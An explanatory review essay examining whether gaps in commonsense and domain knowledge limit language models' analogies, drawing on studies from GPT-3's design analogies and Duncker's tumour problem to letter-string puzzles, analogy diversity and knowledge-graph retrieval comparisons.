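# Commonsense and domain knowledge as a limit on language models, and structured knowledge bases as a remedy

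## Language models, knowledge bases and the two questions

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A knowledge base stores facts in a fixed format that a program can query. Researchers have often combined the two, usually hoping the knowledge base would supply something the model lacked. Whether that hope is sound depends on two questions. Does a lack of knowledge limit what a model can generate? If so, does a structured knowledge base remove that limit?

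Both questions arose in research on analogies. In *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies*, Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) suggested that limited access to commonsense and domain knowledge might keep GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, from producing more insightful analogies, and that a structured knowledge base might help. Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about everyday objects, people and events, such as that a dropped glass tends to break. Domain knowledge is the facts, methods and causal relations of a particular field. The suggestion is plausible but hard to test, because missing knowledge is only one of several reasons an answer may be shallow.

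### How a model generates text, and where its knowledge sits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes a model's basic training as one exercise repeated over a vast amount of web text. The model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and the training program uses the error to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. Developers then train the model further for particular purposes. To write an answer, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. No step in this procedure looks up a fact. The model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because training on many similar sentences has made that token likely.

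Parametric knowledge is knowledge stored in a model's weights. The same fact can also be in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant material and adds it to the prompt. The fact can also be in an outside program, and the model retrieves it with a tool call. *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) gives a minimal example in which the model generates "Calculate(1 + 2)", a calculator runs, and the model receives the result, 3, before it continues writing.

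Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, worked out what the choice between weights and tool costs. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value: Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. One model must produce "Germany" from its weights. Another generates a database query, roughly "find birthplace for Thierry de Sienne", and copies the reply into its answer. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible states, and it needs at least one state for every possible way of assigning values to N people. Hence

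P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ

where Vₐ is the number of values that attribute a can take, and the sum runs over the attributes. The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts.

In their experiments, each invented person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which comes to about 31 bits a person. Small models that had to memorise these facts needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. For models with a database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, these models had memorised their database and did badly when the researchers gave them a new one.

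Knowledge limits a model in one strict sense, because its weights can hold only so many arbitrary facts. Strangers' addresses are an extreme case, since real facts are correlated and take up less room, though Houliston and colleagues still expect the room needed to grow in proportion to the number of facts. The theorem also covers only recall, not whether a model that can report a birthplace can make good use of it.

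Commonsense knowledge is difficult for a different reason. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people mostly write down what is new or unusual, so obvious facts are scarce in training text. They add that a model trained to continue text plausibly will sometimes continue it falsely, that rewording a question can change the answer, and that facts go out of date. A person can learn of a new president from a single sentence, whereas updating that fact in a model means finding and editing the right weights without disturbing the rest. A knowledge base seems to address all of these problems, since its builders can deliberately enter obvious facts and quickly correct an entry. Its usual weakness is incomplete coverage, and Mahowald and colleagues give this as one reason systems with separate stores of knowledge had not become dominant.

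### Triples, graphs and ontologies

Many knowledge bases hold facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Three triples are enough to connect a saucepan with heat:

(saucepan, made of, aluminium) → (aluminium, is a, metal) → (metal, conducts, heat)

A knowledge graph is a large collection of such triples, with the things as nodes and the relations as links between them. The chain above is a path through the graph. Existing resources include WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings; ConceptNet, which collects everyday knowledge; and Wikidata, a general store of facts about millions of things. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) rewrote WordNet as triples, with "is a" links running up and down a taxonomy.

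A path can be correct but useless. Aluminium also leads to aircraft and kitchen foil, so a program that collects every path from "saucepan" will gather many irrelevant ones. *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019) reports that, for the 11 analogy questions whose words had no direct link in ConceptNet, keeping only the 30% of paths that looked most natural gave the best results. Eleven questions is very few, but too many paths also made results worse in the paper's two other evaluations.

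An ontology adds formal definitions of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations they can have. It might specify that "made of" connects an object to a material, which rules out (saucepan, made of, Tuesday). Many ontologies also include rules of inference. Suppose a kind inherits the properties of the wider kind above it, and an object conducts heat if its material does. A program can then derive (saucepan, conducts, heat), although nobody entered that triple. It will draw the same conclusion about the pan's wooden handle unless someone has described the parts separately, and describing objects in that much detail takes a lot of work.

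### Analogies and what they require

The encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a kind of similarity in which two sets of elements share a system of relations, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The standard example compares the solar system with the atom. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons, because in each case small bodies orbit a central mass. Size and colour do not matter. These correspondences are the analogical mapping. The comparison is a cross-domain analogy because the two systems belong to different fields.

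Written as triples, the mapping aligns (planet, orbits, sun) with (electron, orbits, nucleus). A deeper version includes the reason the planets stay in orbit, which is that the sun attracts them. This suggests that the nucleus attracts the electrons too. According to Gentner, people prefer systems linked by relations such as cause over collections of separate resemblances, and they use the links to draw new inferences about the less familiar side. These inferences may be wrong. For example, electrons do not travel along paths like those of planets.

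Knowledge matters here, since nobody can carry over an attraction they have never heard of. But the statement that attraction causes the orbit relates one triple to another, and a simple list of triples cannot express that without some extra device. A knowledge base could therefore contain every separate fact in this analogy and still lack the causal link that makes it a good one. *A Uniform Approach to Analogies, Synonyms, Antonyms, and Associations* (2008) gives a more optimistic view. It treats large analogies as compositions of many small ones of the form "A is to B as C is to D", so progress on the small ones should eventually help with the large ones. Even the small ones require consistent labels. If one entry has "orbits" and another "revolves around", a program that matches relations by name will miss the analogy. *Does Wikidata Support Analogical Reasoning?* (2022) studied, among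 other things, how consistent Wikidata's relations are.

### Formal and functional competence

A language model can give a fluent answer with little knowledge or reasoning behind it, so Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's rules and patterns, such as writing "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on capacities that are not specific to language. They consider four of these: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as a story or conversation unfolds, and social reasoning.

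Mahowald and colleagues based the distinction on evidence from the human brain. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia go on speaking but may no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of their time, up to GPT-4, to be near human level in the form of English and patchy in all functional skills. They recommended systems with separate parts for form and function, whether designers build the parts in or training produces them.

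The distinction is disputed. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in the adult brain do not show that language and thought develop separately. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for the division inside five models. For each of ten tasks, they found the circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task when the rest is disabled. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as the distinction would predict, but the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another. The researchers did find a division when they tested circuits on other tasks, with formal circuits doing better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

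The terms are thus safer for classifying abilities than for describing a model's internals. The verdict on functional competence is also dated, since Hanna and colleagues note that intensive later training has markedly improved models' reasoning. The classification is still useful because it includes world knowledge as only one of the four functional capacities, so a model may have every relevant fact and still fail at one of the other three.

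### Four faults that look alike

Suppose someone asks a model to explain the atom by analogy, and it replies that an atom is like the solar system because both have a centre with smaller things around it. The answer is correct but shallow, because it doesn't mention the attraction between the centre and the things around it. At least four faults could have produced this answer.

A language model that fails to connect the sun's pull with the planets' orbits may have nothing in its weights that links the two, or it may have the knowledge and fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it learned it. They found that the newest models fail far more often to recall facts than to encode them. *GraphMERT* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a model that wrote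 poor triples for a medical knowledge graph, though the required format may have been part of the problem. People also have trouble recalling relevant knowledge. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case by analogy and could have drawn on scenes from films they had seen. The share who did so was 70% when the film resembled the case on the surface, but 30% when only the underlying relations matched.

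A model may also recall a fact without applying it. For example, it may correctly state, when asked, that the sun attracts the planets, but not carry that attraction over to the nucleus. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) studies how models process analogies and treats extracting a relation and applying it to new elements as separate operations. Finally, the task may not have called for depth, as when a prompt asks for a one-line comparison. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their task and participants may account for some of the shallowness they saw.

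Simple changes to the prompt can help tell these faults apart. An experimenter can have the model complete an encyclopedia passage about orbits, then ask for the same fact in other words, then supply the fact and ask again for the analogy, and finally ask directly for causes. But supplying the fact is also what a knowledge base does, and it helps a model that never learned the fact as well as one that failed to recall it, so an improvement does not prove that the knowledge was missing. If the result is disappointing, knowledge may still have been the problem, because the knowledge base may have returned the wrong facts or put them in a form the model handles badly.

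### What a fair test of the remedy needs

An evaluation should at least compare the same model with and without the knowledge base, and the version without it should be a strong baseline. Jacovi reports more than 340 experiments with few-shot tool use, in which a model learns to call a tool from a few demonstrations in its prompt. The baseline models had no tools, but they could answer in whatever way worked best for them or do the tool's job themselves. In almost all settings, tools brought no improvement over these baselines, even on questions about rare things, where one would expect tools to help most. The models, including GPT-3, are now old, and Jacovi already considered explicit training in tool use more promising, but newer models still need to be compared with strong baselines.

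A gain over the unaided model could come from the extra information alone, so testing whether structure helps requires also giving the model the same facts as plain text. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) came close to this comparison. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, a small Llama model scored 64.8 with retrieved passages, 34.3 with triples drawn from the same collection of text, and 50.3 with triples plus their source text. These are F1 scores, which combine the precision and completeness of an answer. However, only about 65% of the answers appeared in the graph, so the test measured information lost in building the graph as well as the effect of its structure. On questions that require several linked facts, a system that used a graph only to find the right passages did slightly better than ordinary retrieval, scoring 63.0 against 60.0.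 *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) re-examined three graph-based methods with better-matched questions and a less biased way of judging answers, and found much more moderate gains than earlier reports had claimed.

The comparison also depends on wording, since a poorly suited template can make either side look worse than it is. *ConceptFormer* (2025) put the same Wikidata facts into prompts with different templates, some using brackets and colons and others only commas, and results at times differed by more than 100%. *OMNIA* (2026), which had models judge whether candidate facts were true, got better results from sentences than from triples on two datasets and the reverse on another.

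Tests of open-ended writing, where no single answer is right, need additional controls. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) had three models propose solutions to 100 problems in battery science. The models received the full graph for each problem (15 to 18 triples), a small selection of triples, triples with scrambled relations, irrelevant triples, or no triples. The researchers scored every output against the full graph and found that even outputs written without any triples contained a substantial part of its content. An evaluator who counted graph terms only in the aided outputs would have credited the graph with knowledge the models already had.

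The remaining comparison is between a model with a knowledge base and a stronger model without one. In the battery study, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of graph. Stronger models may still have a use for graphs, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the three, responded most to having the real graph in place of an irrelevant one. But that response consisted mostly of repeating the graph's terms, and only one expert rated the hypotheses themselves, on five examples. If a newer model with no knowledge base matches an older one that has it, the base was making up for a weakness that ordinary progress removes. If the newer model also gains from the base, as one would expect with private records or events later than its training, the limit is lasting.

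## The GPT-3 analogy study that raised the question

Ding and colleagues studied whether GPT-3's analogies could help people rethink a design problem. Near the end of the paper, they suggest that gaps in GPT-3's commonsense and domain knowledge might explain the limits they saw. None of their experiments tested this explanation, so the case for it depends on how well the results support it indirectly.

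### The prompt and the 480 analogies

The researchers used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and described each problem in four short lines giving its stakeholder, context, goal and obstacle. A good analogy would change the stakeholder and context, to move it into another field, but keep the goal and obstacle similar, to make it useful. The researchers had first tried having the model write an abstract summary of the problem, and informally judged the four-part form much better.

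The researchers wrote six problems, including choosing a college major, distributing food that is about to expire, and finding new work for drivers as autonomous vehicles arrive. The prompt contained no worked example (zero-shot), one (one-shot) or three (few-shot). One example used a classic problem by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so will also destroy healthy tissue. The example paired this with an army that must capture a fortress although the defenders have mined the main road. Another example paired a sales manager in a recession with a software developer whose website has too many visitors. The researchers did a one-shot run with each of these two examples, as well as one zero-shot and one few-shot run. The four runs each produced 20 analogies per problem, for a total of 480.

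One researcher judged whether each analogy was potentially useful and whether it repeated an earlier one, without knowing which prompt had produced it. A program measured how close each analogy was in meaning to the original problem.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Similarity to the problem | Potentially useful | Duplicates | Unique and potentially useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
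| One (sales manager) | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| One (tumour and fortress) | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Three | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

Ding and colleagues write that about 80% of the analogies were "potentially useful" with one example and about 40% with none, but these figures come from different columns of their table. Without an example, 68% were potentially useful, and 43% were both useful and unique. Much of the gain from adding an example therefore came from less repetition. For the problem of choosing a major, the zero-shot prompt kept producing analogies about recent college graduates looking for a job. Adding the tumour example almost eliminated duplicates, even though it contains nothing about education or careers, so GPT-3 must already have had other fields to draw on.

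### What people did with the analogies

For the user study, the researchers used 108 analogies from the tumour-and-fortress run and recruited 110 people online. Each participant worked on one problem with two analogies, which gave 220 responses. Participants first added details to the problem and proposed a solution. They then read an analogy, listed similarities and differences, described how they might add to or change their understanding of the problem, proposed a new solution and rated the analogy's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

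One of the problems concerned travel agencies reopening after the pandemic, and one participant received this analogy:

| | Design problem | GPT-3's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Owners of a travel agency | A farmer |
| Context | Pandemic restrictions have eased and people want to travel | Restrictions on pesticides have eased |
| Goal | Reopen the business | Use pesticides to increase the crop |
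| Obstacle | Too few employees, because people have left the industry | The farmer cannot afford pesticides |

The participant replied that the agencies' real trouble was money. After being closed for so long, they could not afford to pay staff, and without staff they earned even less. The participant was rejecting the obstacle stated in the problem, and the farmer's lack of money probably prompted this idea. The analogy shows almost no knowledge of farming.

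The median helpfulness rating was 4 out of 5. Participants added something new in 185 of the 220 responses (84%) and explicitly rejected an element of the problem in 23 (10.45%). Ding and colleagues counted rejections because design research considers willingness to drop a goal or assumption central to creative reframing. Participants who added something tended to give slightly higher ratings (correlation 0.26). Rejection had no relation to the ratings (0.01), though 23 cases are too few to rule one out.

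The researcher's earlier judgements of usefulness did not predict the participants' ratings either, with a correlation of −0.03. Ding and colleagues caution that only one person made those judgements. The judgements also varied little, since about 85% of the analogies in the user study had been judged potentially useful.

### From shallow analogies to missing knowledge

Ding and colleagues took the low rate of rejection as a reason to doubt that the analogies could spark deep insights. The researcher who had screened the 480 analogies also remarked informally that many were quite diverse but lacked deep details about any particular domain. This led Ding and colleagues to wonder whether the insightfulness of a model's analogies "may be bounded by the degree to which the model has access to" detailed knowledge of a domain, including commonsense and physical knowledge. They credited the idea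 to earlier work by Webb and colleagues, in which GPT-3 had failed on a physical reasoning problem. They also linked it to Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence, suggesting that GPT-3's analogies might owe more to formal competence.

Ding and colleagues posed the remedy as a further question, asking what analogies might result from combining a language model with more structured sources, such as commonsense knowledge bases, domain ontologies or models of the physical world. Their one example of such a combination was a prototype that used ChatGPT as an interface to Wolfram|Alpha.

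The experiments never varied the model's knowledge. All 480 analogies came from the same model, and no prompt supplied facts about farming, tourism or any other domain. No comparison group worked with experts' analogies or without analogies, so it is unclear whether 10.45% is a low rejection rate for this task.

The details of the design also give some support to the other cause that Ding and colleagues acknowledged, the task and the participants. The participants were online workers with about half an hour for everything. The instructions had already trained them to add details, and the coders recorded a rejection only when a participant stated it directly. One participant, also working on the travel agencies, read about a sick child who refuses medicine and won't go to bed, then proposed that the owners send former employees personal letters with individual offers. Ding and colleagues interpreted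 this as a new understanding of the problem as one of persuasion, but the participant proposed a solution without restating the problem.

The prompt's format explains the screener's remark at least as well as missing knowledge does. Four short lines are too few to explain how a farm's finances work, and the worked examples were equally brief. The fortress example even leaves out the idea that made it famous, splitting the army into small groups that approach by different roads. A model that followed this pattern would write analogies without deep detail, however much it knew.

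### InstructGPT's science analogies

In a slightly earlier experiment, Bhavya, Xiong and Zhai asked for fuller explanations (*Analogy Generation by Prompting Large Language Models*, 2022). They tested InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models further trained to follow instructions, on concepts from school science. In one task, the model received a concept, such as Bohr's model of the atom, and had to find its own comparison. In the other, it received both halves of an analogy, such as the atom and the solar system, and had to explain how they were alike. Three crowd workers judged whether each analogy was meaningful.

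The largest model's analogies passed 70.05% of the time when it chose its own comparison, compared with 66.67% for analogies that people had posted on homework-help sites. Its pass rate fell to 53.79% when it had to explain a given pair, while human analogies for the same concepts passed 71.88% of the time. The model scored 66.99% on the same 21 concepts when it was free to choose the comparison, so the concepts did not cause the drop.

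Bhavya and colleagues thought the model was more likely to have seen some analogy for a concept in training than the exact pair in the prompt, and they warned that it might have memorised the analogies it got right. If so, explaining a given pair is the better test of analogical reasoning. But the model may also have known too little about the particular thing it had to use. The share of meaningful analogies rose from 1.90% for a model with 0.3 billion parameters to 70.05% for one with 175 billion. This is consistent with the small models knowing too little, although large models also differ from small ones in other ways.

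One case in the study shows how a model can make a factual error even when it has the relevant knowledge. The model had to explain how a frog's breathing is like blowing up a balloon. At the least random setting, it lost track of the frog and wrote of "the rubber of your lungs". At a more random setting, it kept to the frog's respiratory system and did not mention rubber. This is only one case, and the least random setting scored slightly better on average.

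### Why newer models return to the same domains

GPT-3 and InstructGPT are long out of date, but newer models still repeat themselves when they make analogies. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) collected ten analogies for each of several hundred sentences from ten models, including Grok 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model then sorted each set of ten by the field the analogies came from. On average, each set covered only about two fields. Grok 4.5 had the widest range, with 3.5. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models repeatedly used comparisons such as a book or a quiet river.

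These figures need some care because the printed prompts request one sentence at a time, with no instruction to avoid repetition, so a model that gives its best answer every time will repeat itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, raise a related objection to an earlier claim that models' metaphors for time fall into just two groups. Their analyses contradicted that claim, and they found that much of the apparent sameness was what one should expect from answers to the same prompt. They left open whether models are too alike in general.

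In the appendix to Shen, de Sousa and colleagues' paper, changing the instructions widened the range of fields the models used in their analogies. Averaged over the five open models and three datasets, a plain request produced 2.1 fields per ten analogies, and a request to be as creative and diverse as possible in the choice of domain produced 3.0. The models already knew the extra fields, so missing knowledge does not explain their narrower range under the plain request. Average quality, as scored by another model, fell from 4.3 to 3.8 out of 5 when the range widened.

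In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) obtained a much larger effect, again without adding any knowledge. They gave three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) 50 research problems and collected 150 proposed solutions to each. When they asked for solutions, or for solutions from other fields, the proposals came from only seven or eight distinct fields per problem. In their method, the model first lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them, then uses those relations to build an analogy to another field, and then looks for a solution there. This produced nearly 3.5 times as many fields as the better of the two simpler prompts. The number of model calls does not explain the difference, because their method and the prompt that asked for other fields both used two calls per solution.

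The results also contained the kind of detail that Ding and colleagues' screener had missed. One analogy compared an implant that releases a cancer drug into the body with an underground tank leaking chemicals into groundwater. In both cases a fixed source releases a substance into uneven material, where it spreads and other processes carry it away. The model then proposed adapting a specific program that hydrologists use to predict how pollution moves through an aquifer. People judged this method's solutions more novel than those from the prompt that asked for other fields in 78% of comparisons, and considered 67% of this method's solutions a reasonable approach to the problem.

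The narrow choice of domains is therefore mostly a fault of selection, and missing knowledge explains it poorly. It is a "sampling" fault only in a broad sense, because most of the problem lies in the model's probabilities, which heavily favour a few familiar answers, rather than in decoding, the step that picks each token from those probabilities. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues changed only the decoding, raising the randomness and then drawing from the 20 likeliest tokens, and the average for the open models rose from 2.1 fields to only 2.4.

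Later training seems to be one cause of the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced it to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. Training on example answers had preserved variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the people who compare answers tend to favour conventional ones, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and the model learns this preference. The same paper found that some combinations of model and training data produce too much variety, so narrowness is not inevitable.

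Language models also leave knowledge unused when they write poetry, where it is easy to count. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all its rhymes. In a much smaller collection of published human poems, the most common 1% made up 12%.

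A narrow range of answers can look like an advantage. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, compared six models with people on 846 word puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". Raters scored the answers of five of the models slightly higher than people's, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The lead disappeared when the researchers compared only the most frequent answers. Those made up 85% of the models' responses and 64% of people's, so the models had done better on average mainly by giving fewer unusual and weak answers. The experiment itself caused part of this concentration, because the decoding settings for the four open models excluded the least likely words. The models also had good alternatives, since 217 of the 1,869 rated answers that only models gave scored higher than the best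 human answer to the same puzzle.

### Whether newer models' analogies are still shallow

Ding and colleagues worried about depth, which a model can lack even when it draws on many fields. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, came closer to measuring depth because they chose the fields themselves. They gave 140 people and seven models everyday products to improve. In one condition, each product came with a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus for a backpack. One of the researchers scored all 1,400 ideas from this condition on a scale from 1, for borrowing only the source's appearance, to 5, for borrowing a mechanism or a principle of organisation.

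Most of the models' ideas scored near the top of the depth scale, and most of people's ideas scored near the bottom. For a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while the models suggested paint with tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. For the backpack, people proposed thorns to deter thieves, and the models proposed fins that collect drinking water from the air. A separate group of about 1,000 raters found the models' ideas more original and more useful on average, but less feasible. One person assigned the depth scores, but the contrast with the farmer and his pesticides is clear. Current models do write analogies that carry a mechanism from one field to another, and those in this experiment did so without a knowledge base.

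Knowledge may still matter to depth. Liu, Dubova and colleagues consider the models' broad knowledge one possible reason for their high scores, and cite an experiment on people that supports the idea. When asked what a floating balloon is like, novices tended to name other things in the air, such as a kite, while expert geoscientists named other cases of something less dense rising through something denser, such as warm water in a cold sea. More domain knowledge went with deeper analogies, as Ding and colleagues had supposed for GPT-3.

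Two other results suggest that knowledge is only part of the explanation. When the researchers told models to answer as an artist who attends to how things look, the models proposed pickle-green cars too, so an instruction was enough to make a knowledgeable model give shallow ideas. And the two models with the most original ideas, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, benefited from being given a source when it was remote from the product. If their only advantage were knowing more, they should have needed this help less than the other models did. Liu, Dubova and colleagues infer that these two models may be better at using a remote idea once they have it. The experiment cannot separate that skill from knowledge, because it recorded only finished ideas and the developers have not disclosed the two models' training data.

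## GPT-3 and a problem in physical reasoning

Ding and colleagues took the idea that missing knowledge limits a model's analogies from a small experiment with practical problems in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022). The researchers mainly tested text-davinci-003, a slightly later version of GPT-3, on puzzles such as completing a pattern or a pair of words. It did as well as people or better on most of them. They then used a few prompts to test whether GPT-3 could solve a problem by analogy, and discussed its answers without scoring them.

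### The doctor and the general

The first problem was Duncker's, about the doctor, the rays and the tumour. GPT-3 also received the fortress story, this time with its solution, in which a general sends small groups of soldiers down different roads at once. The doctor can likewise aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they destroy tissue only where they cross.

Given the doctor's problem alone, GPT-3 proposed brachytherapy, a real treatment in which doctors place a radioactive source in or near the tumour. When the prompt also included the story about the general, it proposed the crossing rays. It also matched the general with the doctor, the dictator in the fortress with the tumour, and the army with the rays.

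Webb and colleagues then put the story between two irrelevant ones, about wine merchants and identical twins. GPT-3 went back to brachytherapy and added stereotactic radiotherapy. It described the second treatment as one focused beam, although it usually works by crossing many beams, as in the solution. When given a hint that one of the stories might help, GPT-3 proposed crossing rays again. People in the original experiments had responded to distracting stories and hints in much the same way. The hint contained no medical or military facts, so GPT-3 already had the knowledge it needed and had failed to use it.

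GPT-3 could give the year and journal of the original study, so its training data may have included the solution. Webb and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the details. It also solved the problem when first given less familiar stories, in which a research assistant repairs a sealed light bulb with laser or ultrasound beams from several sides.

### The genie and the gumballs

The second problem came from a study of children. A child sits at a table with a bowl of gumballs within reach and an empty bowl farther away, and has to move the gumballs to the empty bowl without getting up. The child can use a walking cane, a sheet of posterboard, a cardboard tube long enough to reach the far bowl, scissors, string, tape, paper clips and rubber bands.

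Some children first heard about a genie who wanted to move his jewels from an old bottle to a new one. In one version, he used a magic staff to pull the new bottle next to the old one. Most children who heard this version used the cane to pull the empty bowl closer. In the other version, he rolled his magic carpet into a tube and sent the jewels through it. Most children who heard that version rolled up the posterboard, although they already had a tube.

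GPT-3 received the problem as text. Without a story, its answer was six steps that fastened the tube, string and cane together and ended with the gumballs in the empty bowl, without explaining how they got there. After the staff story, its solution was to cut the tube in half, place one half in each bowl, join the halves with rubber bands and pull on the cane. Rubber bands cannot join two halves that sit in separate bowls, and pulling the cane would not move anything through the tube.

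GPT-3 could nevertheless answer questions about the analogy. It matched the old bottle with the full bowl, the new bottle with the empty bowl and the jewels with the gumballs. Webb and colleagues inferred that its difficulty probably came from a lack of physical reasoning skills, not from trouble with analogical mapping. They suggested that this lack was partly due to training on text alone, and noted that the children had real objects in front of them.

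GPT-3's answers support this inference only in part. After the carpet story, it found essentially the children's solution. It proposed cutting the posterboard in two, rolling one piece into a tube, putting an end in each bowl and pushing the gumballs through with the cane. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement and object only to some unnecessary steps.

GPT-3's mapping after the staff story was also incomplete. When the researchers asked whether the analogy suggested a solution, GPT-3 answered that the genie had stretched his staff between the bottles, and that a rope and a cane could transfer the gumballs. This answer matched the objects but left out the most important relation, pulling the destination closer, which is the step that solves the problem.

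GPT-3 had a similar weakness in another of the study's tasks, where it had to choose which of two stories had the same pattern of causes as a first story from a different field. Its choices were not reliably better than chance, and students did much better. The failure with the gumballs may therefore be due as much to weak causal mapping as to weak physics. Webb and colleagues did not ask GPT-3 simpler questions, such as whether half a tube would still reach the far bowl, so it is unclear whether it lacked the physical facts or failed to apply them.

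### Letter puzzles that need no knowledge of the world

Webb and colleagues could attribute GPT-3's failure to the physics in the problem because GPT-3 had done well on analogies without physics. In one set of puzzles, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way, to i j k m. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 may have seen such puzzles in training. They wrote versions it was unlikely to have seen, using a shuffled alphabet that began x y l k w b f and steps of two letters instead of one. In this alphabet, b comes two letters after k, so x y l k changes to x y l b.

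GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the altered puzzles in four of the six types, while 121 students still did well. It kept up with them only on the two types that require deleting or rearranging letters in the string. Hodel and West concluded that its earlier success probably depended on familiar material. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about several models by changing one assumption of a familiar task, for example by setting arithmetic problems in base 9.

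The prompt contained the whole shuffled alphabet, so GPT-3 was not missing any fact about the world. Its failure shows that something other than commonsense or domain knowledge can limit a model's analogies. The failure also weakens the inference about the gumballs, which relied on the assumption that GPT-3's ability to make analogies was sound.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu defended that assumption in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the altered puzzles also test counting, since the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models count badly. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one puzzle, q a h v changed to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote a program to look up the positions, found that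 the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, and correctly answered k w b t.

According to the version published in 2025, GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the puzzles, and GPT-4 with code did about as well as people. When the researchers told GPT-4 with code not to run any, it scored 22.5%, so the gain came from the code. Thinking before answering also helped GPT-4, but not enough to match people. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 with code still got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong. In nine of these, it had to extend a sequence by a two-letter step, but it assumed the step was one letter instead of using code to measure it.

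Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the argument about counting because a solver needs to know only which letter comes after b, not that b is the sixth letter. When they asked GPT-4 directly about letters that had moved in their altered alphabets, it named the next letter every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. Yet it often did not apply these relations when solving analogies, and got only 45% of the simplest ones right across all their alphabets, compared with 75% for people.

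The disagreement comes partly from differences between the puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles used steps of one letter, and some of their alphabets had only two letters out of place. Hodel and West's puzzles used steps of two letters in a fully shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters in such an alphabet only 10.8% of the time. Difficulty with counting is therefore a good explanation for Hodel and West's results but a weaker one for Lewis and Mitchell's. Both sets of experiments are also old, and neither included models trained to reason at length before answering.

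The code gave GPT-4 a reliable way to work with information it already had, but no new facts. Webb and colleagues compared counting with physical reasoning because a failure in either can hide an ability to make analogies. If they are right about the gumball problem, a tool that handles the physics should help with it, as code helped with the letter problems.

### A physics simulator in the prompt

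Ding and colleagues proposed combining a language model with structured sources, including models of the physical world. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mind's Eye*, had already combined a language model with a model of the physical world, though they tested the system on textbook physics, not analogies.

A small language model translates the question into a scene description for MuJoCo, a program that calculates how objects move. If one ball in the question has a greater mass than the other, the description gives them masses of 10 and 1. MuJoCo then simulates the scene, and another program puts the relevant result into a ready-made sentence, such as "X and Y will have the same acceleration." GPT-3 receives the question with this sentence as a hint and writes the answer.

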